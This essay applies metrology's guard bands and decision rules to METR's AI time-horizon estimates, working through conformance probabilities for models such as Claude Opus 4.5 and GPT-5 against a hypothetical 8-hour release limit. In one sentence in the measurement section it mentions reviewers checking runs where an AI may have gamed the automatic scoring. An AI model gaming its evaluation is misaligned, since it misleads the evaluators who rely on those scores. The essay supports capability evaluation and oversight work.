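# Guard bands and decision rules from metrology, applied to AI time horizons

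## How a measured value is compared with a limit, and how an AI time horizon is measured

Metrology, the science of measurement, covers how an inspector should pass or fail an item against a limit when no measurement is exact. A grocery scale's error or a driver's speed can measure slightly inside the limit when the true value is slightly outside it. Metrologists have written decision rules that specify in advance how to account for this uncertainty. Many of these rules use a guard band, a margin between the limit and the reading at which an item passes.

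An AI's time horizon is also a measured value. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI agent (a language model that works on its own with software tools) completes about half the time. METR, a research non-profit, has published horizons for dozens of AIs, and for some of them the top of the error bar is more than ten times the bottom. Such wide error bars would make the inspector's problem harder for anyone who set a limit on the horizon. Metrology already has rules for handling this problem, but they work only if horizon estimates meet the conditions the rules depend on.

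### Who writes the rules

Conformity assessment determines whether a product, process, system, person or organisation meets stated requirements. JCGM 106:2012 is the main text on the role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment. It comes from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which seven international organisations set up in 1997 to maintain the standard guide to measurement uncertainty and the field's standard vocabulary. The same text appears as ISO/IEC Guide 98-4 and as the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) guide *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012).

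Working laboratories more often start from *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), published by ILAC, the global association for the accreditation of laboratories and inspection bodies. The guidelines leave the mathematics to JCGM 106. According to Eurachem's *ILAC publishes revision of ILAC Guidance on Conformity and Decision Rules*, the 2009 edition mainly presented rules with guard bands, while the 2019 edition also describes the rule without a guard band more clearly. The new edition was prompted by ISO/IEC 17025:2017, the standard for testing and calibration laboratories, which requires a laboratory that issues a pass or a fail to define its decision rule and, unless the specification already contains one, agree it with the customer.

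ILAC expects this agreement before measurement begins because the same reading can pass under a narrow guard band and fail under a wide one. A laboratory that chose the rule after seeing the reading could often decide the result. For the same reason, a verdict of "conforms" means little unless the reader knows which rule was used.

### Limits, guard bands and the probability of conforming

Take a regulation under which waste water may contain no more than 10 nanograms of mercury per litre. The quantity that the inspector wants to know, the true concentration, is the measurand. The 10 ng/L is the tolerance limit, T: the bound that the true value must respect. The inspector never sees the true value, only a measured one, and so needs a second number, the acceptance limit, A, which is the bound that the measured value must respect for the sample to pass. The guard band is the gap between the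 two:

w = T − A

If the inspector passes only samples that measure 8 ng/L or less, the guard band is 2 ng/L. A guard band can also be zero, or negative when the acceptance limit lies beyond the tolerance limit.

An inspector can make two kinds of mistake. The probability of passing a sample that breaks the limit is called the consumer's risk, because the item's user usually bears the consequences. The probability of failing a sample that respects the limit is called the producer's risk. Moving the acceptance limit lowers one risk and raises the other. OIML treats the choice of both limits as a business or policy matter and only calculates the consequences.

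The calculation requires the measurement's uncertainty. After measuring, the inspector has a best estimate, y, and a distribution of plausible true values around it. The standard uncertainty, u, is the standard deviation of that distribution. Certificates more often quote the expanded uncertainty, U = ku, where k is a coverage factor, usually 2. If k is 2 and the distribution is normal (a bell curve), the interval from y − U to y + U has about a 95% probability of containing the true value.

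From y, u and T one can work out the conformance probability, the probability that the true value respects the limit given the measurement. For an upper limit and a bell-shaped spread it is

pc = Φ((T − y)/u)

The fraction is how far the estimate is below the limit, measured in standard uncertainties. Φ, the standard normal distribution function, converts that distance into the share of the area under the bell curve on the permitted side of the limit.

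OIML works through this calculation for a Zener diode, an electronic component that starts to conduct backwards at a set voltage. The specification requires a breakdown voltage no greater than −5.40 V. The measured value is −5.47 V, with a standard uncertainty of 0.05 V. This is 0.07 V below the limit, or 1.40 standard uncertainties, so the probability that the diode conforms is Φ(1.40) = 0.92, or 92%. If the uncertainty were half as large, the probability would be 99.7%. A reading exactly on the limit gives 50% whatever the uncertainty. A 95% probability requires a reading 1.64 standard uncertainties below the limit, and a 99% probability requires 2.33.

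Reports often contain only an interval, with no description of the distribution behind it. If an entire 95% interval lies within the limit, the conformance probability is at least 95%. If the interval crosses the limit, the conformance probability can't be determined without knowing the shape of the distribution. This causes most of the difficulty with AI horizons, because the published intervals are so wide that they cross almost any limit near the estimate.

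All of this holds only under conditions that OIML sets out at the start. The item must have a property that one number can express, defined precisely enough to have essentially one true value. The limit must be a fixed constant. Whoever measures must have corrected for every known significant systematic error and be able to describe the remaining uncertainty as a probability distribution or as an estimate with an interval of stated probability. The simple use of the formula also assumes that the inspector knew little about the item beforehand. A diode on a test bench nearly meets these conditions. For an AI's time horizon, each condition needs checking, which requires some knowledge of how METR measures it.

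### How METR measures a time horizon

Measuring an AI time horizon requires inference, as ordinary measurement does. An inspector infers the length of a steel gauge block from a micrometer reading, using a model that allows for effects such as thermal expansion. METR infers a time horizon from many passes and failures, using a model of how success declines as tasks get longer.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines the measurand exactly. For a given distribution of tasks, let p(t) be the AI's average success rate on tasks that take a human time t. If p(t) falls steadily as t grows, the 50% horizon is the one value of t at which p(t) equals 0.5. This definition gives every AI a single true value, as metrologists require, but only after someone chooses the distribution of tasks. The horizon can depend heavily on that choice. In an article for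 METR, a main contributor to the original horizon study reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks.

The Time Horizon 1.1 version of METR's own task collection has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take humans from about a second to more than 20 hours. The tasks are grouped by similarity into 79 families of 1 to 20 tasks each.

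To find how long a task takes humans, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean averages the logarithms, so one very slow person does not dominate. For 29% of the tasks, by Nguyen and Fithian's count, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's value instead. The people METR times are new to the task, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to picture a "2-hour task" as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the project would need less time.

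The AI then attempts each task several times. METR now describes six independent runs per task, and an earlier note gives eight as typical. A program scores each run as pass or fail, and human reviewers check runs in which the AI may have gamed the scoring.

To turn the passes and fails into one number, METR fits a logistic curve for each AI separately:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

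Here t is the human time of the task and p is the predicted chance of success. The fit has two unknowns, h and β. The horizon h is the task length at which p is one half, because the bracket is zero when t = h and σ(0) = 1/2. The slope β sets how fast p falls as tasks get longer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes the same curve, with natural logarithms, as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). This form makes it easier to see that p depends on t and h only through their ratio.

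METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely, weighting each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks, which keeps large families from dominating the fit.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, provides an example of such a curve. METR's announcement, reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, puts the AI's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. These two points determine the whole curve and imply a β of about 0.58, which is a shallow slope. The curve predicts success on about 71% of attempts at one-hour tasks and about 43% at eight-hour tasks.

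A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, and an AI may succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across the data. In 83% of the pairings of an AI with a task, all the runs had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. A seventh or eighth run on the same task therefore adds little information, and an estimate depends mostly on which tasks are in the collection.

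METR calculates its error bars with a hierarchical bootstrap. A bootstrap imitates the random variation in sampling by drawing new samples from the existing data with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. METR's program draws families first, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. It refits the curve to the redrawn data and records the new h. After many repetitions, METR publishes the range that holds the middle 95% of the recorded values. This interval covers random variation in which tasks and runs METR ended up with, but not other sources of error, such as mistakes in the human times.

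### A hypothetical limit of 8 hours

Suppose a rule allowed the release of an AI only if its true 50% horizon, on the distribution of tasks that METR's collection represents, were no more than 8 hours. This limit is invented for illustration. It is an upper tolerance limit, T = 480 minutes. An AI conforms if its true horizon is 480 minutes or less, whatever its measured horizon.

Horizon estimates already inform judgements about risk. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it called the model a low-risk incremental improvement and cited a 50% horizon between 75 and 350 minutes. It considered that range alongside its reviewers' impressions, manually scored tasks and results on other benchmarks. METR did not require the horizon to stay below a fixed limit, a rule that would have relied more heavily on the estimate.

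Eight hours is a convenient limit because it is about one working day and METR's tasks include some that are longer. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so a limit of, say, 40 hours would be outside the range it can measure reliably.

Such a limit would restrict one summary of an AI's success curve, and two AIs with the same horizon can have very different chances of success on tasks of any other length. An AI under the limit could still do eight-hour tasks: Opus 4.5's horizon is well under it, but by the fitted curve the model completes more than four in ten tasks of that length. The eight hours refer to how long a person would take, not how long the AI runs, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would.

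### From a published interval to a standard uncertainty

In December 2025, METR announced an estimated time horizon for Opus 4.5 of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes), with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (109 to 1,225 minutes). The interval includes the limit of 480 minutes, so under the rule for bare intervals we can't conclude whether the time horizon conforms. The formula requires u, and calculating u requires assuming a shape for the distribution.

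A normal distribution in minutes cannot describe the uncertainty in METR's estimate of 289 minutes. The 95% interval of a normal distribution is 3.92 standard deviations wide (1.96 on each side), and METR's interval is 1,116 minutes wide, so u would be 1,116 divided by 3.92, or about 285 minutes. A normal distribution centred on 289 minutes with that standard deviation puts more than 15% of its probability below zero, but a task cannot take negative time. It would also be symmetric, while METR's interval extends 180 minutes below the estimate and 936 minutes above it.

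A logarithmic scale keeps the uncertainty interval for a time horizon above zero and removes most of its lopsidedness. Equal distances on this scale stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as long as the step from 8 hours to 16, and zero is infinitely far away. The scale also suits METR's method, because the fitted curve depends on log t and log h, where t is the task length and h is the time horizon, and METR describes its uncertainty as a factor, historically about two in each direction.

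The natural logarithms of the lower bound, estimate and upper bound (109, 289 and 1,225 minutes) are 4.69, 5.67 and 7.11. Dividing the interval's width, 2.42, by 3.92 gives u = 0.62. Because the estimate is not in the middle of the interval, one can also compute u separately for each side by dividing the distance from the estimate to that end by 1.96. The logarithm of the 480-minute limit is 6.17, which is 0.51 above the logarithm of the estimate. Dividing this difference by u and applying Φ gives the conformance probability.

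| Part of the interval used | Width in natural logs | u | One u as a factor | Probability that the true horizon is 8 hours or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole interval | 2.42 | 0.62 | 1.9 | 79% |
| Upper arm only | 1.44 | 0.74 | 2.1 | 75% |
| Lower arm only | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 85% |

On this scale u has no unit. A u of 0.62 means that one standard uncertainty multiplies or divides the horizon by about 1.9. The expanded uncertainty, U = 2u, is about 1.23, or a factor of 3.4 either way. A guard band is also a factor, because subtracting w from the logarithm of the 8-hour limit divides the limit by e^w.

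The three values of u would agree if the spread followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Instead, the upper arm is 1.5 times as long as the lower one, and the middle of the interval on that scale is about 6 hours, well above the estimate. METR attributes this to the task collection it used in December 2025, which had only 14 tasks of 8 hours or more, too few to constrain the right-hand end of the fitted curve. METR said at the time that the high upper bound did not reflect what Opus 4.5 could do, and that it would be surprised by a horizon above 20 hours.

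The shallow slope adds to the uncertainty. With β at 0.58, a redrawn sample that raises the predicted success rate at 4 hours 49 minutes from 50% to 60% doubles the time at which the curve crosses 50%. When there are many long tasks, failures on them pull the curve back down, but when there are few, some redrawn samples contain hardly any such failures and the curve crosses 50% at a much longer time. The long upper arm therefore mainly reflects the limits of the measuring instrument, much as a kitchen scale that goes up to 5 kg cannot be used to distinguish 6 kg from 9 kg.

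For an upper limit above the estimate, the upper arm is the natural choice because the probability in question lies on that side. The value for the whole interval, 0.62, is the usual summary and a reasonable compromise. The choice shifts the conformance probability by a few points, which is small compared with the other doubts. Using the bootstrap directly would remove the need to choose, because the share of refitted horizons at or below 480 minutes would replace the formula. The metrologists' procedures allow for such numerical distributions, and METR has published its analysis code and data.

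The decision rules need a u, so applying them to time horizons means treating the bootstrap spread as a description of the true horizon. This is a working assumption. A bootstrap interval describes how much the estimate would move if METR had drawn other tasks and runs, whereas the metrologists' u describes what one should believe about the true value after measuring. A 95% confidence interval does not in general have a 95% probability of containing the true value. The two come close when the sample is large, the spread is regular and little else is known. With only 14 long tasks, the sample is small where it matters, and METR's doubt about anything above 20 hours is itself additional knowledge. The study author writing for METR says "I really have no idea" whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

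METR measured Opus 4.5 again in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, and estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The enlarged collection has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The same conversion gives u = 0.37 and a conformance probability of 86%. Although the estimate moved closer to the limit, the case for conformity became stronger because the uncertainty shrank by more than the distance to the limit did.

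Two things complicate the comparison. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and accepts that this slightly changes the quantity it is estimating. A metrologist would call this a change of measurand, as if the second voltmeter had tested a slightly different property of the diode. On 3 March 2026, METR also corrected a penalty in its fitting procedure that had mistakenly made every curve a little too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 20%, which would put Opus 4.5 between 4 hours 16 minutes and 5 hours 20 minutes. A METR employee's essay, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, rounds Opus 4.5's horizon to about five hours.

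The December 2025 measurement of Opus 4.5 is still the most useful worked example, although the model is no longer near the top of the field and METR measured much longer horizons before its series ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. The estimated time horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes, with u = 0.62 on the natural-log scale, and the limit is 8 hours. The estimate is clearly below the limit, but its uncertainty interval extends far above it, so the verdict depends on the decision rule.

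## Weighing instruments: passing whatever measures inside the limit

The simplest decision rule has no guard band. An item passes if its measured value is on the permitted side of the tolerance limit, and fails otherwise. Metrologists call this simple acceptance, or shared risk. Claude Opus 4.5 passes under this rule because its measured time horizon, 4 hours 49 minutes, is below the 8-hour limit. But inspectors who use simple acceptance normally also require the measurement itself to be good enough, and most of the rule's reliability comes from that requirement.

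### Two conditions for passing a scale

Legal metrology applies the law to measuring instruments that the public depends on, such as shop scales and fuel pumps. To verify a scale, an inspector puts a reference weight on it and subtracts the known mass from the reading. The difference is the error of indication, e. Regulations set a maximum permissible error, Emax, in each direction. In the example that OIML gives from legal metrology, an instrument passes if

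|e| ≤ Emax and U ≤ Emax/3

where U is the expanded uncertainty of the inspector's measurement of e, with a coverage factor of 2.

Suppose a scale is allowed an error of up to 3 g, and it shows 1,002 g under a 1,000 g weight. The error is 2 g, so the scale meets the first condition. The second condition requires the inspector to know that error to within 1 g either way. If U is 1 g, u is 0.5 g and the limit is two standard uncertainties away. The scale then conforms with a probability of about 98%. If U were 6 g, the same reading would give a probability of only 58%.

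*Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which accredits British laboratories, gives an extreme example of this. An item has a measured value of 0.5 and a tolerance of ±1. If the standard uncertainty is 0.1, the item almost certainly conforms. If the uncertainty is 2, the probability that it conforms is 37%, and if the uncertainty is 10, the probability is 8%. Without a condition on uncertainty, the item passes in all three cases. UKAS concludes that simple acceptance on its own isn't a valid decision rule, because nobody can agree to a risk of undefined size. In its experience, customers who ask a laboratory to "ignore uncertainty" usually have some idea of how poor a measurement they would tolerate, and the laboratory's job is to put that limit in the contract as a number.

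The second condition shrinks the range of readings that carry a high risk of a wrong decision, although for a reading exactly on the limit, a pass or a fail is still wrong half the time. When U is a third of Emax, the probability of a wrong pass exceeds 5% only if the measured error is more than about 73% of Emax. When U is as large as Emax, OIML calculates that only readings in the central tenth of the permitted range have a 95% probability of conforming.

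It also limits how large a wrongly passed instrument's error is likely to be. If the scale in the example has a measured error of exactly 3 g and U is 1 g, there is about a 98% probability that its true error is below 4 g.

Regulations vary in how they apply the fraction. ILAC reports that the international recommendation for shop scales and similar weighing instruments applies the one-third limit to the test weights. The recommendation for systems that measure liquids other than water requires the whole expanded uncertainty to be less than a fifth of the permissible error. OIML (2017), a later guide specific to legal metrology, notes that the total uncertainty for weighing instruments is not always below Emax.

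### Who shares the risk

Simple acceptance is also called "shared risk". According to OIML, the producer and the user agree, openly or tacitly, to share the consequences of wrong decisions. ILAC instead bases the name on the probabilities near the limit, where the risk of a wrong pass and the risk of a wrong fail can each reach 50%.

The developer and the public share the risk of mistakes only over many decisions, since any one mistake hurts just one of them. Suppose that a horizon test has the same uncertainty as the December 2025 measurement, u = 0.62 on the log scale, and that its results follow a bell curve around the true value on that scale. An AI with a true horizon of 12 hours, one and a half times the limit, would measure below 8 hours and wrongly pass about 26% of the time. An AI with a true horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, below the limit by the same ratio, would wrongly fail equally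 often, so the rule favours neither side.

ILAC also states that the recipient of a pass or fail takes the risk, because the recipient specifies the decision rule. This is compatible with OIML's sharing of risk, since OIML divides the risk between an item's maker and user, while ILAC assigns it to the laboratory's customer rather than the laboratory. Both organizations assume that whoever bears the risk had a say in the rule.

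That assumption is weaker for a limit on AI horizons. The developer would ask for the test and receive the certificate, but other people would bear much of the harm from a wrong pass. They would have agreed to the rule only as shoppers agree to the rules for scales, through a government that acts for them. A regulator therefore could not let the laboratory and the developer choose the rule, as ISO/IEC 17025 allows for ordinary commercial tests.

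### Capability indices and the accuracy method

To compare the quality of a measurement with the width of a tolerance, metrologists use the measurement capability index:

Cm = (upper limit − lower limit)/(4u)

Many texts write the width as T, which gives Cm = T/(4u). The 4 is a convention that comes from reporting results as plus or minus 2u. When the permitted error runs from −Emax to +Emax, Cm equals Emax/U, so the one-third condition is the same as Cm ≥ 3.

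One of OIML's examples has a very low index. A motor oil must have a viscosity between 12.5 and 16.3 mm²/s, and a sample measures 13.6 with a standard uncertainty of 1.8. The index is 3.8/7.2, or 0.53. The measured value is inside both limits, but the probability that the oil conforms is only 66%.

Laboratories often quote a test uncertainty ratio instead, such as 3:1 or 5:1, which for a symmetric tolerance is again Emax/U. The test accuracy ratio is easier to find, but it counts only the uncertainty of the reference standard, here the test weight, so OIML's 2017 guide describes the test uncertainty ratio as safer.

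The guide still calls for a separate limit on the reference standard. If the test weights contribute most of the uncertainty, the verdict depends more on the laboratory than on the scale, which is unfair to the manufacturer. Horizon tests have this problem. The tasks serve as the test weights, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty. When METR re-estimated horizons in January 2026, mainly by changing the tasks, its figure for GPT-5 rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. Near a limit, two testers using different tasks could easily reach opposite verdicts on the same AI.

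Electrotechnical laboratories can also justify simple acceptance by using the "accuracy method" in the International Electrotechnical Commission's Guide 115. As OIML describes it, the laboratory uses a well-understood test method and instruments with known maximum errors, keeps conditions such as temperature and humidity within set bounds, and documents its procedures and the competence of its staff. It then assumes that the remaining uncertainty is negligible and compares the reading directly with the limit, without calculating that uncertainty.

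METR already controls much of its procedure. It generally gives its human professionals and the AI agents the same instructions, and checks that each agent had a large enough computing budget. It has also tested the effect of changing the software that runs the tests. On the same set of older tasks, METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes with its own platform and 270 minutes with Inspect, a platform from the UK AI Security Institute. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimates were 122 and 164 minutes. A common procedure would remove such differences between testers, but the remaining uncertainty would not be negligible. The interval for Opus 4.5 was almost equally wide on both platforms, from under 2 hours to over 20. The accuracy method therefore doesn't suit horizon tests, although its controls are worth having.

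### Opus 4.5 under simple acceptance

Opus 4.5 meets the first condition, but its conformance probability is only 79%, or 75% if the upper arm sets u, so its pass has a 21% to 25% chance of being wrong.

The second condition can't be copied directly from weighing. A scale's permitted error has a lower and an upper limit, and Emax/3 is a fraction of the range between them. The horizon has only an upper limit. On a logarithmic axis, the range below that limit extends without end towards zero, so the tolerance has no finite width and Cm is undefined. Treating the width as infinite would make Cm infinite too, and every measurement would qualify, however poor.

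ILAC defines the test uncertainty ratio as the tolerance limit divided by U, but here that ratio depends on the choice of unit. For the December estimate, dividing the logarithm of the limit by U gives 5.0 if the horizon is in minutes and 1.7 if it is in hours, so the same measurement would meet a 3:1 requirement in minutes but fail it in hours.

If we went back to plain minutes, the permitted range would be 0 to 480 and Cm would be about 0.4, far below 3. But this calculation assumes a symmetric spread in minutes, which fits the estimate badly.

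### A ceiling on uncertainty for horizon tests

A one-sided limit needs a ceiling on the uncertainty itself. UKAS gives a simple model: a vehicle passes if it measures below 2,200 kg and the expanded uncertainty is no more than 100 kg. For horizons, where uncertainty acts as a multiplier, the ceiling should be a factor. A regulator that allowed a factor of two either way would pass an AI if

measured horizon ≤ 8 hours and U ≤ ln 2

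Since U = 2u and ln 2 is 0.69, the second condition requires u to be at most 0.35. If an AI measured exactly 8 hours with u = 0.35, the probability that its true horizon was below 16 hours would be about 98%. METR also describes roughly a factor of two as the usual precision of its estimates.

The table applies this ceiling to the December estimate for Opus 4.5 and to four estimates that METR published in January 2026 with the enlarged task collection, before its correction in March.

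| AI and date of estimate | Horizon and 95% interval (minutes) | u | U as a factor | Probability that the true horizon is 8 hours or less | Within a factor of two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, January 2026 | 121 (74 to 201) | 0.25 | 1.7 | over 99.9% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4, January 2026 | 101 (58 to 170) | 0.27 | 1.7 | over 99.9% | Yes |
| GPT-5, January 2026 | 214 (117 to 480) | 0.36 | 2.1 | 99% | Narrowly misses |
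| Claude Opus 4.5, January 2026 | 320 (170 to 729) | 0.37 | 2.1 | 86% | Narrowly misses |
| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 289 (109 to 1,225) | 0.62 | 3.4 | 79% | No |

The two estimates that meet the ceiling are for AIs with time horizons so far below 8 hours that no one would need a careful rule to pass them. Estimates are least precise for the AIs nearest the limit, where tasks are scarcest. The ceiling would also prevent GPT-5 from passing, even though it has a 99% probability of conforming.

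A factor of two is lenient by the standards of legal metrology. Under the one-third condition, a scale that just passes has about a 98% probability of a true error below four-thirds of the limit. The same protection for horizons would require U to be a factor of 4/3 and u to be about 0.14, and none of these estimates comes close. An AI with a true horizon of 12 hours has a 26% chance of measuring below 8 hours with the December uncertainty, compared with 12% if U is at a ceiling of two and about 0.2% if U is at a ceiling of 4/3.

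If u is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, as it is for a simple average, METR would need about 15% more tasks of the same mix to bring the January estimate for Opus 4.5 within a factor of two. To bring it within a factor of 4/3, METR would need almost seven times as many tasks in total, or about 1,500. This calculation is rough, and adding long tasks would help more than adding short ones. Long tasks are also the hardest to calibrate. METR had successfully timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and had to estimate the length of the others.

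The rule must also specify what happens when a test's uncertainty exceeds the ceiling. OIML's 2017 guide treats the test as failed until someone reduces the uncertainty or widens the permissible error. UKAS's example of a pressure limit includes a third outcome, "Retest", for measurements that are too uncertain. A retest suits time horizons better, since an AI shouldn't fail because the test has too few tasks. The retest would need new tasks, because rerunning the old ones would mostly reproduce the same luck, good or bad.

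### Whether simple acceptance suits horizons

Simple acceptance has two advantages for a regulator. Testers only need to know whether the width of the uncertainty distribution is under the ceiling. They don't need to know its shape, which is the least certain part of the Opus 4.5 estimate. Every tester also applies the same 8-hour limit. ILAC notes that regulators often account for uncertainty indirectly because guard bands based on each laboratory's own uncertainty would give each laboratory a different acceptance limit.

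The limit may also already contain a margin. OIML's 2017 guide points out that many permissible errors allow for the likely uncertainty of the test, and warns against counting that uncertainty twice. If a regulator chose a limit of 8 hours because it was worried about AIs at 16 hours, simple acceptance with a ceiling of two would already give it about 98% confidence that an accepted AI was below 16 hours.

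These advantages depend on good measurement, and critics doubt that horizon tests provide it. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that METR's intervals are too wide to separate AIs whose abilities obviously differ, such as GPT-4 from March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024. The criticism is somewhat too harsh for comparisons between AIs. Each interval includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but METR gives the AIs largely the same tasks, so much of the resulting error is shared and cancels out. That error does not cancel when an AI is compared with a fixed limit of 8 hours, so the criticism applies fully to that comparison.

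Even with a good measurement, the risk of a wrong pass is high close to the limit. In a UKAS example on surface roughness, where the upper limit is 1.9 and the standard uncertainty is 0.05, the probability of a wrong pass is 2% for a reading of 1.8, 16% for 1.85 and 50% for 1.9. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong pass does. OIML's 2017 guide recommends shared risk where the consequences of false acceptance are not too severe, which is usually true of a shop scale that is a gram or two out. A government that restricted the release of AIs by their horizon would presumably consider exceeding the limit much more serious than that, so it would have good reason to demand a margin below 8 hours as well as a precise test.

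## Machined parts: passing only what measures inside the limit by a margin

Inspectors of machined parts routinely pass a part only if its measured size is inside the tolerance by at least the width of a guard band, a rule metrologists call guarded acceptance. ISO 14253-1, the international standard for inspecting workpieces by measurement, makes this the default way to show that a part meets its specification. The rule greatly reduces the risk of passing an item that doesn't conform, but it also means that many items that do conform don't pass. Claude Opus 4.5 passes the 8-hour limit under simple acceptance but not under guarded acceptance.

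### The width of the guard band and the risk of a wrong pass

UKAS gives an example in which a calibration error must be within 0.02 mm of zero and the expanded uncertainty is 0.002 mm. If the guard band is as wide as the expanded uncertainty, an item passes only if its measured error is within 0.018 mm of zero. An item with a measured error of 0.019 mm is inside the tolerance but doesn't pass. The guard band takes up a tenth of the tolerance, which most machine shops can accept.

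Inspectors usually set the guard band as a multiple of the expanded uncertainty:

w = rU

To find how much protection a given r provides, take the worst reading that still passes, which is one exactly on the acceptance limit. It lies a distance w inside the tolerance limit, so its conformance probability is Φ(w/u). With U = 2u, w/u is 2r, and so

maximum risk of a wrong pass = 1 − Φ(2r)

If r is 1, the reading is two standard uncertainties inside the limit and the risk is 2.3%. Readings further inside have a smaller risk. The formula contains only r, so a guard band of U gives the same protection for a steel shaft as for an AI, as long as the uncertainty follows a bell curve and the inspector knew little about the item beforehand.

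The formula covers a single limit, but a shaft has both a smallest and a largest permitted diameter, so it needs a guard band at each end. If the tolerance is very narrow, the true value could be beyond either limit. UKAS says the usual risk figure for w = U still holds if the tolerance is at least about one and a half times as wide as the 95% interval. The 8-hour limit has no lower counterpart, so this complication doesn't arise for horizons.

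ILAC lists common choices of r with the specific risk of each, which is the probability that the decision about a particular item is wrong. The last column below applies each guard band to the 8-hour limit, using the uncertainty of the December 2025 estimate for Opus 4.5 (u = 0.62 on the log scale).

| Rule | Guard band | Maximum risk of a wrong pass in ILAC's list | 1 − Φ(2r) | Horizon must measure below |
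|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six sigma | 3U | under 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 12 min |
| Three sigma | 1.5U | under 0.16% | 0.13% | 1 h 15 min |
| ILAC's 2009 rule | U | under 2.5% | 2.3% | 2 h 20 min |
| ISO 14253-1:2017 | 0.83U | under 5% | 4.8% | 2 h 52 min |
| Simple acceptance | 0 | up to 50% | 50% | 8 h |

ILAC's figures are rounded upper bounds. Its 2.5% is the share that a 95% interval leaves out on each side. The formula gives slightly less because it uses a coverage factor of 2 instead of the exact 1.96. Customers can also choose their own r, such as 1.16 for a maximum risk of 1%.

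The data on AI time horizons can't support the risk levels in the top rows of the table. A risk of one in a billion depends on the far tail of the bell curve, and the interval for Opus 4.5 is already visibly lopsided much closer to the center. The rows for U and 0.83U are the ones worth applying, because they depend on the part of the distribution that a 95% interval describes.

### Two defaults for the same standard

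The published guides give different default guard bands for ISO 14253-1 because they describe different editions of it. OIML's guide, which dates from 2012, gives a guard band of U, with a maximum risk of 2.3%. ILAC's guide cites the 2017 edition and lists a guard band of 0.83U, with a maximum risk of 5%.

The two defaults seem to start from different round numbers, a width of U and a risk of 5%. A guard band of U is easy to apply because U is already on the certificate, and the resulting risk is 2.3%. A guard band of 0.83U seems to have been worked out from the 5% risk, since it equals 1.66 standard uncertainties and the conformance probability reaches 95% at 1.645. The older width is still used, and UKAS described it as typical in 2024.

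In the calibration example, changing to the newer default would move the acceptance limit from 0.018 mm to about 0.0183 mm, which few machinists would notice. For a horizon as uncertain as that of Opus 4.5, the same change would move the limit by half an hour. If a law cited ISO 14253-1 without naming the edition, people could dispute which limit applied.

### The measured horizon that would earn a pass

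The guard band divides the 8-hour limit by e^w. With u at 0.617 before rounding, the two calculations are

w = U: 480 / e^(2 × 0.617) = 480 / 3.44 = 140 minutes, or 2 hours 20 minutes

5% risk: 480 / e^(1.645 × 0.617) = 480 / 2.76 = 174 minutes, or 2 hours 54 minutes

Opus 4.5's measured horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes is well above both acceptance limits, and it fails with u taken from either arm of the interval. The upper arm is the relevant one, because a wrong pass happens when the true horizon is longer than the estimate. Its u of 0.74 lowers the acceptance limits to 1 hour 50 minutes and 2 hours 23 minutes. The lower arm, which is the most favourable to the developer, raises them only to 2 hours 57 minutes and 3 hours 32 minutes.

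When w = U, a regulator could check whether the top of the published 95% interval is below 8 hours, without calculating u. This is almost the same as requiring the reading to be inside the limit by U, because the top of the interval is 1.96u above the reading and U is 2u.

The next table applies the rule to the January 2026 estimates as well, each with its own uncertainty.

| AI and date of estimate | Measured horizon | u | Acceptance limit, w = U | Acceptance limit, 5% risk | Passes? |
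|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, January 2026 | 1 h 41 min | 0.27 | 4 h 37 min | 5 h 6 min | Yes |
| o3, January 2026 | 2 h 1 min | 0.25 | 4 h 48 min | 5 h 16 min | Yes |
| GPT-5, January 2026 | 3 h 34 min | 0.36 | 3 h 54 min | 4 h 25 min | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, January 2026 | 5 h 20 min | 0.37 | 3 h 48 min | 4 h 21 min | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 0.62 | 2 h 20 min | 2 h 54 min | No |

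GPT-5 passes with a guard band, although it narrowly failed to meet the factor-of-two ceiling under simple acceptance. A guard band compares the test's imprecision with the distance from the limit, so an AI whose measured time horizon is well below 8 hours can pass even on a fairly imprecise test.

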